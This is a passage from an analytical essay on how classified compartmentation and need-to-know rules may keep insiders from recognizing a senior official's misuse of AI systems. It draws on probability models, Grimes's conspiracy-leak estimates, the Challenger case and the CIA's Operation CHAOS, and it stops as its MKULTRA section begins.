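# Compartmentation and need-to-know as obstacles to insiders recognizing AI misuse

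## What is compartmentation, and why might it hide the misuse of AI?

Compartmentation is the practice of dividing secret information into parts and granting access to each part separately. Armies, intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories use it so that one spy or careless employee can expose only part of what the organization knows. It works together with the need-to-know rule, under which even people with a security clearance get secret information only if their jobs require it. Both practices are much older than artificial intelligence (AI) and now apply to it. In May 2026 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

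Compartmentation rules that keep a secret from foreign spies also keep it from colleagues. If a senior official turned a classified AI system against political opponents, most of the people who built and ran the system might see only an ordinary task. Compartmentation may therefore leave few insiders able to recognize the abuse, and the official would need the cooperation or silence of only those few. An insider here is anyone who works in or for a program, including contractors, lawyers, technicians and the suppliers of its AI models.

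### From clearance to first task

The basic US rules for classifying information are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order still governed the system in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives body that oversees classification. Officials classify information at one of three levels, based on the harm they would expect from its disclosure: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The level alone does not determine who may see the information.

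Take an imagined engineer, Ana, whose employer has a contract to adapt an AI model for US intelligence work. Under the White House order she must meet three conditions before she sees anything classified:

- An agency head, or someone the agency head designates, must find her eligible for access, usually after a background investigation. This is her clearance.
- She must sign an approved non-disclosure agreement, a promise not to reveal classified information to anyone without authorization. Her training covers the criminal, civil and administrative penalties for breaking it.
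- She must have a need-to-know. An official must determine that she requires the specific information to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function".

Whoever holds a document must check all of this before showing it to her, so a Top Secret clearance does not give access to every Top Secret file.

Ana's project draws on intercepted communications, which are typically sensitive compartmented information. This is intelligence, often about sources and methods, that agencies keep in separate control systems to which people must be admitted separately. Some secrets are also protected by a special access program, which has stricter safeguards and access limits than the classification level alone would require. Only six senior officials or their principal deputies may create one without the President's authorization. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find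 that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules would not protect it. The number of people with access must be "reasonably small". According to AcqNotes' *Special Access Program*, a reference page on defense purchasing, such programs may require their own non-disclosure agreements, and sensitive compartmented information may be their best-known form in intelligence work.

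Under the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), an umbrella special access program contains compartments, which can contain sub-compartments, and each of these is a special access program in its own right. Someone admitted to one compartment does not automatically have access to a neighboring one.

Suppose Ana's work falls in such a sub-compartment. Her manager nominates her, and an official approves a program access request. A security officer then "reads her in" by giving her an indoctrination briefing on what the program protects and having her sign a further agreement. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025), which applies to contractors as well as officials, sets out procedures from nomination and polygraph tests to a debriefing when access ends.

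Her first task is to make the model better at identifying when two phone numbers belong to the same person and at ranking that person's contacts. She works on an air-gapped network, physically cut off from the public internet, and tests her code on made-up numbers. She does not know whose real numbers the finished tool will process, which office will read the rankings, or what legal authority covers the search. A colleague in another compartment loads the real lists, and a lawyer elsewhere has read the authorization. Neither may tell her anything unless she needs it for her job, and she does not need it because her code runs equally well whoever the targets are.

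The executive order lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the whole reveals a connection that no single item reveals. Similarly, each fragment Ana handles looks innocent because somebody else holds the information that connects the fragments.

### The ban on classifying information to hide violations of law

US rules do forbid using secrecy to hide wrongdoing. Section 1.7 of the White House order bars anyone from classifying information to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error", or to prevent embarrassment. An official who breaks this rule knowingly, willfully or negligently faces sanctions including reprimand, removal and loss of access to classified information. Under section 1.8, authorized holders of information who believe in good faith that its classification is improper are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it.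 Agencies must ensure that these holders suffer no retribution, and the holders can appeal to an interagency panel.

The weakness of that procedure is that only an authorized holder can start it. An authorized holder must meet all three access conditions, including need-to-know, so Ana cannot challenge the classification of a target list she has never seen. The program's leaders chose who could see it. If nobody they admitted objects, no reviewer learns that there is anything to review.

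A holder who doubts that a document was properly classified must still make a claim about why it was classified, because the ban covers only classification *in order to* conceal a violation. An official can usually give another reason for classifying it, such as protecting intelligence sources. Even a successful challenge changes the document's status but does not affect the operation it describes.

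Few challenges reach the panel. In fiscal year 2024 it received one appeal from an authorized holder, at the National Security Agency, and upheld the classification but ordered more precise markings, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). That figure excludes challenges that agencies settled internally, so it doesn't measure how often staff object. Review outside the agency is rare, however, and may also be slow. In August 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office put the panel's backlog at more than 1,200 appeals of all kinds, more than half of which were there because an agency had missed a deadline.

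### Recognizing an abuse and being willing to stop it

Misuse means the use of an AI system by people in authority for unlawful or illegitimate ends. The misuser is the person or small group directing it, normally someone senior. Two invented cases give an idea of the range:

- An intelligence chief takes an AI model built for tracking foreign agents, has it search the messages and travel records of opposition politicians and of the journalists who talk to them, and passes the results to the ruling party before an election.
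- A president who has lost an election has a few loyal officers reconfigure the AI agents that run military supply and communications so that they accept orders from that group alone. Units that refuse to support the president lose fuel and contact with their commanders.

A mistaken targeting recommendation would not count, however serious, and neither would a lawful use that staff happen to dislike.

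To obstruct either plan, an insider must recognize the use as an abuse, decide to act on that knowledge, and then refuse the work or report it to someone able to intervene. Recognizing the abuse requires both seeing what the system is doing and knowing that no valid authority covers it. An analyst who reads the politicians' messages sees what is being done. But if a supervisor tells him that a court has approved the search, and he is not allowed to read the court's order, he can carry on in good faith. Compartmentation can hide the target list from the engineer and the legal file from the analyst.

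A person who fully understands an abuse may still go along with it out of fear, ambition, loyalty or agreement with the aim.

Whistleblower protection, meaning rules that shield people from retaliation when they report wrongdoing, helps once somebody has recognized a wrong. It makes reporting less risky, and it often comes with a lawful recipient for the report, such as an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. The no-retribution rule for classification challenges works in the same way. No protection that Congress could write would help Ana, who is improving the matching of phone numbers and has nothing to report. Someone with a vague unease may take it to an inspector general who has wider access and can find out the rest, but even that person must first have glimpsed something wrong.

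Governments can also make reporting harder. Wakeman (2026), in *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress*, described an executive order under which companies must report requests from Congress and withhold what the administration deems privileged, or risk losing their contracts. Companies that supply AI models to classified networks are contractors too. Such a restriction makes it harder for a company to pass on what it already knows, whereas compartmentation affects whether anyone at the company knows it at all.

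### Deep and shallow secrets

Journalists, courts and voters could in principle ask the questions that insiders do not. Whether they can do so in practice depends on how well hidden the secret is. *Deep Secrecy* (2010), by the legal scholar David Pozen, analyzes this using a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988 for private dealings. Suppose an employee knows that her boss held a closed-door meeting about her performance, but not what anyone said there. The content of the meeting is a shallow secret, because she knows enough to ask about it. If she does not know that the meeting took place, its content is a deep secret, and she does not know to ask.

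The same problem limits public records law. *What is deep secrecy* (Unredacted, 2010) notes that people can hardly use the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets the public ask for government records, to request information they do not know exists.

Pozen treats the depth of a state secret as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how early they learn it. In the deepest secrets, a few officials in similar positions hide a policy's existence from everyone else, inside government and out, so that nobody else can check or influence it. He expects illegal programs to be deeper secrets than legal ones, other things being equal, because people assume that officials follow the law.

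Who knows a secret can matter as much as how many people know it. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, known only to the agency's leadership and a few White House officials. The CIA officers share a background and are professionally skilled at concealment. If several Justice Department lawyers learn of the plot, they will probably object, because their main job is to enforce the law. If they cannot stop the plot themselves, they may take their objections to other officials, and then even more people will know about it.

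Depth also depends on how broadly one describes the secret. Pozen points out that everyone in wartime America expected the government to be developing weapons, but hardly anyone could have anticipated a nuclear one. Similarly, the White House has publicized the agreements to put AI models on military networks, so the presence of those models is at most a shallow secret. The use of one of them to search opposition politicians' messages could still be a deep secret.

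A deep secret can be kept even from people inside the organization. Ana has a clearance and has signed agreements, but she is as much an outsider to that search as any newspaper reader. Special access programs make such ignorance routine. The Federation of American Scientists (2013), a research organization, explained that the existence of an "unacknowledged" program is itself classified, and that "waived" programs are also exempt from the normal notice to Congress.

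Someone misusing AI does not strictly need a deep secret. Jenny-Brooke Condon, a law professor, argues that shallow secrets can also conceal illegal government conduct. The public may know that a program exists while the government refuses to disclose what it does. But a reporter or plaintiff can at least ask about a program they know exists.

### The argument in premises

The case against compartmentation in AI programs comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

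1. Misuse on a large scale needs many hands: engineers, data handlers, operators, analysts, lawyers and suppliers.
2. People who understand that they are taking part in an abuse may refuse or expose it.
3. Compartmentation cuts the number of people who understand.
4. The misuser therefore needs fewer willing people, that is, fewer who will knowingly take part or keep quiet.

A misuser of AI still needs some knowing partners, because somebody has to choose the targets and use the results. Everyone else can work without knowing the purpose, and the misuser does not have to arrange anything unusual to keep them from learning it. The barriers already exist for ordinary security reasons, so an engineer who runs into one has no cause for suspicion.

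Premise 3 looks the firmest, since compartmentation exists to stop people from seeing the whole. Premise 1 is weaker than it used to be, because an AI system can do much of the reading, matching and summarizing that once took an office full of analysts. If premise 1 fails, the misuser still needs few willing people, but mainly because of automation rather than compartmentation.

Premise 2 is the most open to doubt. Its "may" could mean anything from near certainty to a remote chance. Pozen's lawyers object in a thought experiment, but real officials have careers and loyalties that may keep them quiet, and agencies choose people for secret work partly because they are discreet. If nearly everyone who understood an abuse went along with it, keeping the others ignorant would help the misuser little, and opening the program to all its staff would hardly make it safer. But if even a small share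 would object, the number who understand matters a great deal, because a single report can expose the whole operation.

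## How much does dividing knowledge reduce the chance that someone objects?

Simple arithmetic can show how the chance that someone objects to an abuse changes as fewer people understand it. Nobody has measured the quantities involved for any AI program, so the figures are only illustrative.

### The chance of at least one objection

A basic model needs three quantities:

- N is the number of people who take part in the operation, knowingly or not.
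- q is the share of them who see enough to recognize the abuse.
- s is the chance that someone who recognizes the abuse acts on it, by refusing the work or reporting it, at some point while the operation lasts.

A participant objects only if she both recognizes the abuse and acts, and the chance of that is q times s. The chance that she does not object is 1 − qs. If the participants decide independently of each other, the chance that none of them objects is 1 − qs multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − qs)^N. So the chance of at least one objection is:

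1 − (1 − qs)^N

Suppose an operation has 1,000 participants and only 1% of the people who recognize an abuse would object. If everyone can recognize it, about ten people can be expected to object, and at least one objection is nearly certain. If compartmentation cuts q, the share of participants who can recognize the abuse, to 2%, only 20 people understand, and the chance of an objection falls to about 18%. In an operation of 50 people, the same cut lowers the chance from about 39% to 1%. A thousand participants is plausible, since a great many people worked on Stellar Wind, the secret surveillance program that the National Security Agency (NSA) began in 2001.

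| Share who can recognize the abuse (q) | Chance of an objection, N = 1,000 | Chance of an objection, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | over 99.9% | 39% |
| 50% | 99% | 22% |
| 10% | 63% | 5% |
| 2% | 18% | 1% |

*(s = 1% throughout)*

Mild compartmentation hardly helps someone misusing a large program. If each person who understands the misuse has a 1% chance of objecting (s = 1%), preventing half of the 1,000 participants from understanding it still leaves a 99% chance that someone objects. For a given s, this chance depends on the absolute number of people who understand, N times q. At s = 1%, it is about 50% when 69 people understand, whatever the size of the program.

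The result is just as sensitive to s. With 1,000 participants and q at 2%, increasing s from 1% to 10% raises the chance of an objection from 18% to about 86%, and reducing it to 0.1% lowers the chance to 2%. The same two unknowns come up in research on international AI agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, considers whistleblower programs as a way to catch governments that break such agreements. The programs' effectiveness is unclear, according to the paper, because it "depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices".

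### When the abuse is visible only to someone with two pieces

A program's access rules partly determine q. Suppose a program has ten compartments, and only someone admitted to two particular ones can see the abuse. In the case of Ana, the imagined engineer, one could hold the target list and the other the legal authorization, since neither reveals the abuse on its own.

If each person holds one of the ten compartments, nobody can recognize the abuse. If each person holds two at random, 1 person in 45 can recognize it, because only one of the 45 possible pairs is the revealing pair. If each person holds five, 2 in 9 can, because 56 of the 252 possible combinations include both revealing compartments.

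| Compartments each person holds | Share who can recognize the abuse | Chance of an objection (N = 1,000, s = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 45 | 20% |
| 3 | 1 in 15 | 49% |
| 5 | 2 in 9 | 89% |
| 10 | all | over 99.9% |

Slightly wider access can therefore make a large difference. Giving each person access to three compartments instead of two triples the number of people who can recognize the abuse. Splitting the evidence more finely reduces that number. If recognizing the abuse took three particular pieces instead of two, only 1 in 12 of the people with five compartments would have them all.

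In the top row, each person holds one compartment, and the chance that anyone objects is zero no matter how large the program is or how brave its staff are.

Real agencies do not assign access to compartments at random, and a misuser who controls access can make sure that nobody outside a trusted circle holds both of the pieces of information that together reveal the misuse. But some legitimate jobs require both pieces, such as checking that each target falls within the legal authorization. The misuser would have to fill that job with an accomplice, leave it empty or deceive whoever does it.

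### Grimes's estimate from exposed conspiracies

David Robert Grimes, a researcher at the University of Oxford, tried to estimate from real cases how long a group can keep a secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to test popular claims such as the one that NASA faked the moon landings. For a group of constant size, he gave the chance L that the secret has come out after t years as:

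L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

Here N is the number of conspirators, and p is the chance that each one gives the secret away in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them leaks within a year. It has the same form as the objection formula, with p in place of qs, and Grimes used it as a constant rate of exposure.

Grimes fitted p to three cases. In the first, Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the NSA's PRISM program for collecting internet users' communications. In the second, the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed African-American men with syphilis and withheld penicillin after it was known to cure the disease. In the third, the FBI chemist Frederic Whitehurst revealed that the bureau's laboratory was using unsound forensic methods. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at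 least one half by the time each secret came out, and solved for p.

| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

For his predictions he used the lowest rate, about four in a million, which favored the conspirators. Even so, to keep the risk of exposure under 5%, a group could have only about 2,500 members over five years, or 125 over a century. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 had known of a faked moon landing, the secret would have had a 95% chance of coming out within four years.

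The paper contained a mathematical error, which readers discussed in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) within a week of publication. Grimes had multiplied the leak rate at a given moment by the number of years elapsed, which is correct only if the group stays the same size. For groups whose members die or leave, his curves showed that the chance of a secret having already come out fell over time, which is impossible. In March, Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the multiplication with an integral, which adds up the changing leak rate over the whole period. He argued that his main conclusions stood because he had calculated them for groups of constant size.

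The corrected formula still cannot give more than a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, even if every conspirator is certain to talk. This limit hardly matters for small groups with low leak rates, but it makes very large conspiracies look more durable than they should.

### People who had no secret to leak

A more serious problem with applying Grimes's leak rate to a compartmented program is that he counted many people who probably didn't know the secret. For PRISM, he counted the entire NSA staff of 30,000. He acknowledged that far fewer probably knew of the program, and said he used the high figure to keep his estimate of p low. For Tuskegee, he used the present-day number of officers in the whole Public Health Service. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that the size of an institution has little to do with how many people in it can find out about a particular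 secret. He quotes the philosopher M Dentith, who points out that NSA employees may process data without knowing it was obtained illegally.

If only 2% of the NSA's staff, or 600 people, knew about PRISM, Grimes's method gives a leak rate of about 205 in a million, fifty times his figure. At that rate, a secret understood by 50 people would have about a 6% chance of exposure over six years, instead of 0.1%. Grimes's low rate is therefore poor evidence that informed people keep quiet, because it counts people who never knew the secret among those who kept it.

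Grimes accepted that only participants with adequate knowledge of a deception should count toward N, the number of conspirators in his model. He thought this might apply to political conspiracies but not to scientific ones, since other scientists would check the data. Hagen thinks that even a faked moon landing might have needed only a few hundred people who knew about it. By Grimes's figures, 418 people could keep a secret for 30 years with less than a 5% risk of exposure.

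Hagen's other main objection is that p may be biased in the opposite direction. Grimes could study only conspiracies that were exposed, which tends to make p too high, and nobody knows how many stayed secret. Grimes also recognized this possibility, but expected his other assumptions to outweigh it. Because the model relies on three very different cases and has two large biases in opposite directions, it cannot give a trustworthy value of s for a classified AI program. It does support Grimes's more modest point that successful conspiracies probably stay secret more by keeping their numbers low than by finding people who never leak.

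### Loyal circles and people who copy each other

The objection formula assumes that everyone who understands the operation has the same chance, s, of acting, but a misuser would try to choose people whose s is low. If 20 people understand an operation and each has a 1% chance of acting, the chance of an objection is 18%. If the 20 are hand-picked loyalists with a 0.1% chance each, it drops to 2%. Compartmentation makes this selection easier because someone already has to decide whom to read in. Hagen adds that nobody should expect people who keep secrets for a living to be as talkative as political operatives.

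Adding a few people who are more likely to object can undo this advantage. Suppose the operation also needs two lawyers, like the Justice Department lawyers in Pozen's example, and each has a 30% chance of objecting. Adding them to the 20 loyalists raises the chance that someone objects from 2% to about 52%.

Circumstances also affect s. According to *Suspicious conspiracy theories* (2022), the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by leaving. Secret government work is usually not very defectible. Someone who reveals it may lose a career and go to prison, and may gain only a clear conscience. Snowden accepted those risks, so penalties alone do not reduce s to zero.

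The formula is also correct only if people decide independently, and colleagues often do not. Suppose the 1,000 participants are all fully informed but work in 20 teams whose members always do what their team leader does. There are now 20 independent decisions instead of 1,000, and the chance of an objection falls from near certainty to 18%, the same as when compartmentation left only 20 people informed. Opening up a program would therefore achieve little if its staff all waited for somebody else to speak. Copying can also work against the misuser, because one public refusal may encourage others. This would make the first objection harder to contain, though no more likely.

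An objection may not stop anything. According to Grimes, Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. Under the formula, his first letter would count as a success for the safeguard, six years before the scandal came out. An objection may also come too late. Hagen, drawing on the philosopher David Coady, notes that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their purpose. For example, an intelligence chief who spies on the opposition before an election may not care much if the spying becomes public a year later.

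### Guesses, conversations and administrators

People who haven't been told the truth may also guess it. In the large program, 20 people are informed and the other 980 have only fragments. If one in twenty of those 980 guesses correctly, another 49 people suspect the truth. If they were as likely to act as the people who know, the chance of an objection would rise from 18% to 50%. They would probably be less likely to act, because someone with a hunch and no documents has less to report and more reason to fear being wrong.

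People can also combine what they know by talking. In the earlier example, 1,000 people are spread evenly over ten compartments and each person holds only one, so nobody can recognize the abuse alone. If everyone were paired at random with a colleague and confided in them, about 10 of the 500 pairs would have both revealing pieces between them. Twenty people would then understand, and the chance of an objection would rise from zero to about 18%. But need-to-know rules forbid these conversations, and staff are most likely to talk to teammates who hold the same compartment and can add nothing new.

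Some jobs span several compartments. System administrators maintain computers that several teams use, and security officers, auditors and records staff may deal with many compartments. Ten administrators with access to all ten compartments would alone create about a 10% chance of an objection, if they read the contents and understood them. But an administrator can keep a database running for years without reading it, and encryption may prevent her from reading it.

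Grimes's three cases suggest that people at the edge of an operation can expose it. As Hagen points out, following Dentith, none of the men who exposed these operations was a conspirator. An estimate that counts only the participants would therefore leave out all three men. Whitehurst exposed fraud in which he had taken no part. Peter Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service and went to the press after managers failed to take his concerns seriously. Secrecy was already weak in his case because the researchers had published their results in medical journals.

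### What coordination costs the misuser

Someone has to coordinate the separate tasks for the operation to work. If Ana's software keeps confusing two politicians with similar names, she needs examples of the errors to fix it, and she would learn from real examples whom the system is tracking. The misuser can have an accomplice disguise the examples, accept a worse tool or let Ana into the circle. Each option has a drawback. If coordination required widening the circle from 20 people to 60, the chance of an objection at s = 1% would rise from 18% to 45%. An AI system that did some of the coordinating would keep the circle smaller.

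Companies that secretly fix prices face a similar problem, because they have to communicate to agree on prices, but every contact can become evidence. In *The Social Organization of Conspiracy* (1993), the sociologists Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner studied price-fixing among American makers of heavy electrical equipment in the 1950s. OpenScienceASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”* summarizes their comparison of three conspiracies within the industry. Switchgear and transformers involved fairly simple, regular orders, so the conspirators could use a decentralized system with a buffer between senior and junior levels. Turbines required more complex and ambiguous decisions, so that conspiracy had the most centralized communication. One would expect a legal business to do the reverse, centralizing simple work and delegating complex work.

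Holding a central position in a conspiracy raised a participant's chance of a guilty verdict the most, followed by belonging to a decentralized conspiracy. Senior executives in the centralized turbine conspiracy were also more likely to be found guilty. All three conspiracies were discovered, so the verdicts show who was easiest to convict, not which structure best avoided discovery. Accounts of the study also differ. *Towards a typology of collusive industrial networks* (Pressey, Vanharanta and Gilchrist, 2014) reports its conclusion as the need for concealment leading to centralized networks under a few people, which fits the turbine conspiracy but not the other two.

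Some kinds of AI misuse are easier to divide into separate tasks than others. Searching the messages of a fixed list of politicians every night is routine, and staff could do it on standing instructions without meeting anyone who knows its purpose. Taking control of military supply systems during a disputed election would require new decisions every hour, and the people making them would have to confer and understand the goal.

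Coordination can also draw in junior staff. *High Prices and Low-Level Conspirators* (2022), an article in the *Texas Law Review*, describes how executives usually start price-fixing schemes but often depend on middle managers and salespeople to run them. These employees exchange price plans with competitors, check that everyone keeps to the agreement and help conceal it. According to Pressey and colleagues, a review of cartel research by the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow found that cartels with more members tend to end sooner. Leaks are only one possible reason, since cartel members also cheat each other. A senior official has an advantage here because he can give orders to subordinates, while rival firms have to bargain.

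### Ignorance that nobody planned

The structure of a large organization prevents people from knowing and understanding what others in it are doing, even when nobody intends this. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy." In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she explains that people in one part of a large organization mostly cannot see the work done in other parts. Specialists use language that outsiders cannot follow, and summaries for senior managers leave things out. Even rules meant to spread information can backfire by producing more paper than anyone reads. She also cites research on employees who broke the law unknowingly because each took a legitimate step in a chain that was illegal as a whole.

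Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. Engineers at the company that built its booster rockets had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F (2°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. Vaughan went through NASA's records and found that managers had followed the safety rules and that the disaster was a mistake, not misconduct. Many people had concluded that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule.

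NASA had review panels whose job was to challenge the engineers' judgments of risk. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers relied on what each work group told them. On the night before the launch, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the cold by telephone. The company's representatives left the line to confer, and its managers overruled their own engineers. When they came back on, nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people elsewhere had expected the launch to be called off.

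The data that could have stopped the launch already existed. After the disaster, two investigators who were not engineers compared the temperature at every launch with the damage to the boosters and found a clear connection. Nobody in the work group had made that comparison. People may hold both revealing pieces of information and never think to combine them, a possibility the fragment model leaves out when it treats anyone who holds both as able to recognize the abuse. Some participants in the telephone discussion also had relevant information and kept it to themselves, either out of deference to authority or because they felt they had not worked on the boosters recently enough.

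*Challenger* involved no misuser, so it cannot show how insiders respond to deliberate abuse. It does suggest that q would be well below 100% in any large program, however open, which would make the near-certain objection at q = 100% the wrong baseline for judging compartmentation. Suppose that only 10% of 1,000 participants would recognize an abuse in a program without compartments. At s = 1%, the chance of an objection would be 63%, and compartmentation that cut q to 2% would lower it to 18%. Compartmentation would still help the misuser a great deal, but even without it, the abuse would draw no objection more than a third of the time.

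## Who inside the CIA recognized its domestic spying and drug experiments?

Official inquiries in the 1970s opened the files of two secret programs of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Operation CHAOS, which ran from 1967 to 1974, gathered information on Americans in the antiwar, student and Black Power movements. MKULTRA, which began in 1953, paid for research on controlling human behavior and included tests of LSD on people who did not know they were taking it. For both programs, the record shows which insiders recognized an abuse, what they did about it and how the program became public.

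### What CHAOS collected

The 1947 law that created the CIA gave it no police or internal security functions. Twenty years later, President Lyndon Johnson pressed the agency's director, Richard Helms, to find out whether foreign powers were behind protests in the United States. In August 1967, Thomas Karamessines, who headed the CIA's clandestine service, told the counterintelligence staff to set up a unit to investigate. The main account of that unit is *Special Operations Group*, a chapter in the 1975 report of the Rockefeller Commission, the panel led by Vice President Nelson Rockefeller that investigated the CIA.

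The agency repeatedly found no significant foreign connection. The White House, under Johnson and then Richard Nixon, responded by asking what the CIA had missed, and the unit grew. It compiled about 13,000 files, including 7,200 on American citizens, and a computer index of more than 300,000 people and organizations, nearly all of them American. Analysts indexed everyone named in the source reports. They kept a file on Grove Press because it had published a book by Kim Philby, a Soviet spy in British intelligence, and they collected reviews of a sex film the company had produced. On three occasions, CHAOS used its own agents to spy on purely domestic activity. An agent from a related CIA project became an adviser in a congressional campaign and for a time reported on it to CHAOS.

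The commission concluded that the CIA could properly ask the original question, but that some of this work unlawfully exceeded the agency's authority.

### A compartment within the counterintelligence staff

The counterintelligence staff was already highly compartmented, and CHAOS was isolated within it. The unit, which eventually had 52 people, worked in a vaulted basement. Only the head of counterintelligence and his immediate assistants knew of its proposed operations, and even he did not know everything. According to a CIA memorandum from May 1969, Helms told the chief of CHAOS to keep part of the work from the head of counterintelligence. Both chiefs later said that Helms was the real supervisor, but Helms testified that he had expected CHAOS to report through the normal chain of command, which included the head of counterintelligence.

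The CIA withheld information about CHAOS from the people responsible for checking on such units. During a survey in November 1972, the agency barred the Inspector General's staff from seeing CHAOS files or discussing its operations. It also deliberately told a visiting team from the White House budget office nothing about CHAOS. The Rockefeller Commission found no sign that anyone had asked the CIA's General Counsel whether the work was proper. CHAOS seems to have avoided review by lawyers, whom Pozen expected to object to an illegal plan.

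Witnesses said the secrecy was meant to protect the privacy of the Americans in the files and to keep colleagues who learned only parts of the operation from misunderstanding it.

The commission concluded that isolation had let CHAOS stray beyond the agency's authority "without the knowledge of senior officials". That conclusion is hard to accept in full, given the commission's own evidence. In February 1969 Helms sent Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security assistant, a CIA study of student unrest with a section on American students. In his covering note he called this "an area not within the charter of this Agency" and warned that it would be most embarrassing if anyone learned of the paper. The commission also found that the CIA's top leaders knew at least part of CHAOS was close to being forbidden. The conclusion fits some details better, such as the domestic use of the three agents,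 which Helms testified he had not known about. Because compartmentation can keep senior people ignorant of an abuse, it can also make a false claim of ignorance believable.

### Six hundred people who had been briefed

Despite these barriers, the CIA formally briefed more than 600 people on CHAOS. If each had a 1% chance of objecting, the formula in the previous section gives a more than 99% chance of at least one objection. Not everyone briefed would have seen the worst of it, but some people did object. Some heads of regional divisions resented a headquarters unit working in their territory. Others objected on principle, because they thought domestic work belonged to the FBI. One division wanted "nothing to do" with CHAOS and gave it only one lead to a possible agent.

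Helms overrode them. In September 1969 he assured the heads of the CIA's directorates that CHAOS was lawful and ordered them to support it. A December 1972 memorandum summarized his view that it was legitimate counterintelligence work and that some staff members' dislike of it was no reason to end it.

The objections slowed CHAOS in places but did not end it. The commission's chapter mentions nobody who took what they knew to Congress or the press while CHAOS was running. Congress might not have helped, since the Church Committee, the 1975–76 Senate inquiry led by Frank Church, found that some members of Congress knew of improper intelligence activities and failed to object. In another chapter, the Rockefeller Commission noted that the CIA had chosen almost all its top managers from its own ranks for 28 years.

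### How far a partial view took fourteen managers

In 1971, 14 middle-level CIA officers tried to challenge the agency's domestic work without knowing what it was. They belonged to the Management Advisory Group, which discussed the agency's problems and proposed solutions. Only one of the officers who wrote the group's memoranda on the domestic work had been briefed on CHAOS. The memoranda survive in the "Family Jewels", a file of questionable activities that the CIA (1973) compiled.

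In March 1971 the group told Helms that it opposed any activity that outsiders could see as aimed at people protected by the US Constitution, except in cases clearly related to national security. In November it asked for a severe review of all domestic collection. It admitted that its members who were aware of such work "probably know only parts of the whole picture". But they knew enough to notice a problem with Helms's public statements. In April he had told newspaper editors that "we do not target on American citizens". Employees who knew of the sensitive operations also knew the qualifications that made this statement defensible, and the group doubted that the public would accept them. Much of its concern was about what exposure would do to the CIA.

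Karamessines met the group on December 21. Its members brought up a rumor that a unit under Richard Ober, the chief of CHAOS, was keeping records on supporters of Black Power. Karamessines, who had issued the directive that created the unit, denied it. In his note of the meeting, he suggested that someone might be misinterpreting "fragmentary bits and pieces" seen in the handling of Ober's computer program, though he added that he had not examined this closely. The rumor was largely right. According to the Rockefeller Commission, CHAOS had files on the Black Panther Party, the Nation of Islam and the Student Non-Violent Coordinating Committee, a civil rights group.

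Two weeks later the CIA's executive director complained to the group's chairmen that their second memorandum was a "shotgun approach" and asked them to be specific. The chairmen had heard that the CIA sent a surveillance team to the 1968 Democratic National Convention. One of them said an employee of the Office of Security had told people he was on the team. The head of that office investigated and reported that the Secret Service had borrowed two technicians to check meeting rooms for hidden microphones. The Secret Service apparently called this "audio surveillance", and people who heard the phrase had assumed it meant spying on candidates.

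So the group had one rumor that was mostly right and one that was mistaken, and could not tell which was which. The files that would have settled the first were in a compartment closed to nearly all of the group's members. A manager who wanted to dismiss the whole complaint could point to the mistaken rumor.

In April 1972 William Colby, the new executive director, sent office and division chiefs a statement for supervisors to use when employees expressed concern. It repeated Helms's denials and assured employees that the CIA's activities were consistent with them. Colby asked supervisors to pass up any reports that contradicted it. He had also asked senior officials, including the General Counsel and the Inspector General, to tell him if an earlier draft was wrong or incomplete. But he was relying partly on reviewers who could not see the evidence against his statement. The CIA had apparently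 never consulted the General Counsel about CHAOS, and it barred the Inspector General's staff from the files that November.

Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, had gone public in October 1971 with even less information. He told a news agency that he feared the CIA was already targeting American dissidents, but that he had "just bits and pieces" to go on. CHAOS continued for more than two years after he spoke.

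### The scientists and doctors around MKULTRA

Most of the outside researchers in MKULTRA did not know they were working for the CIA. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's hearing record, *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977), CIA director Stansfield Turner described 149 subprojects. They involved 185 researchers from outside the government and 80 institutions, or 86 by Senator Edward Kennedy's count.

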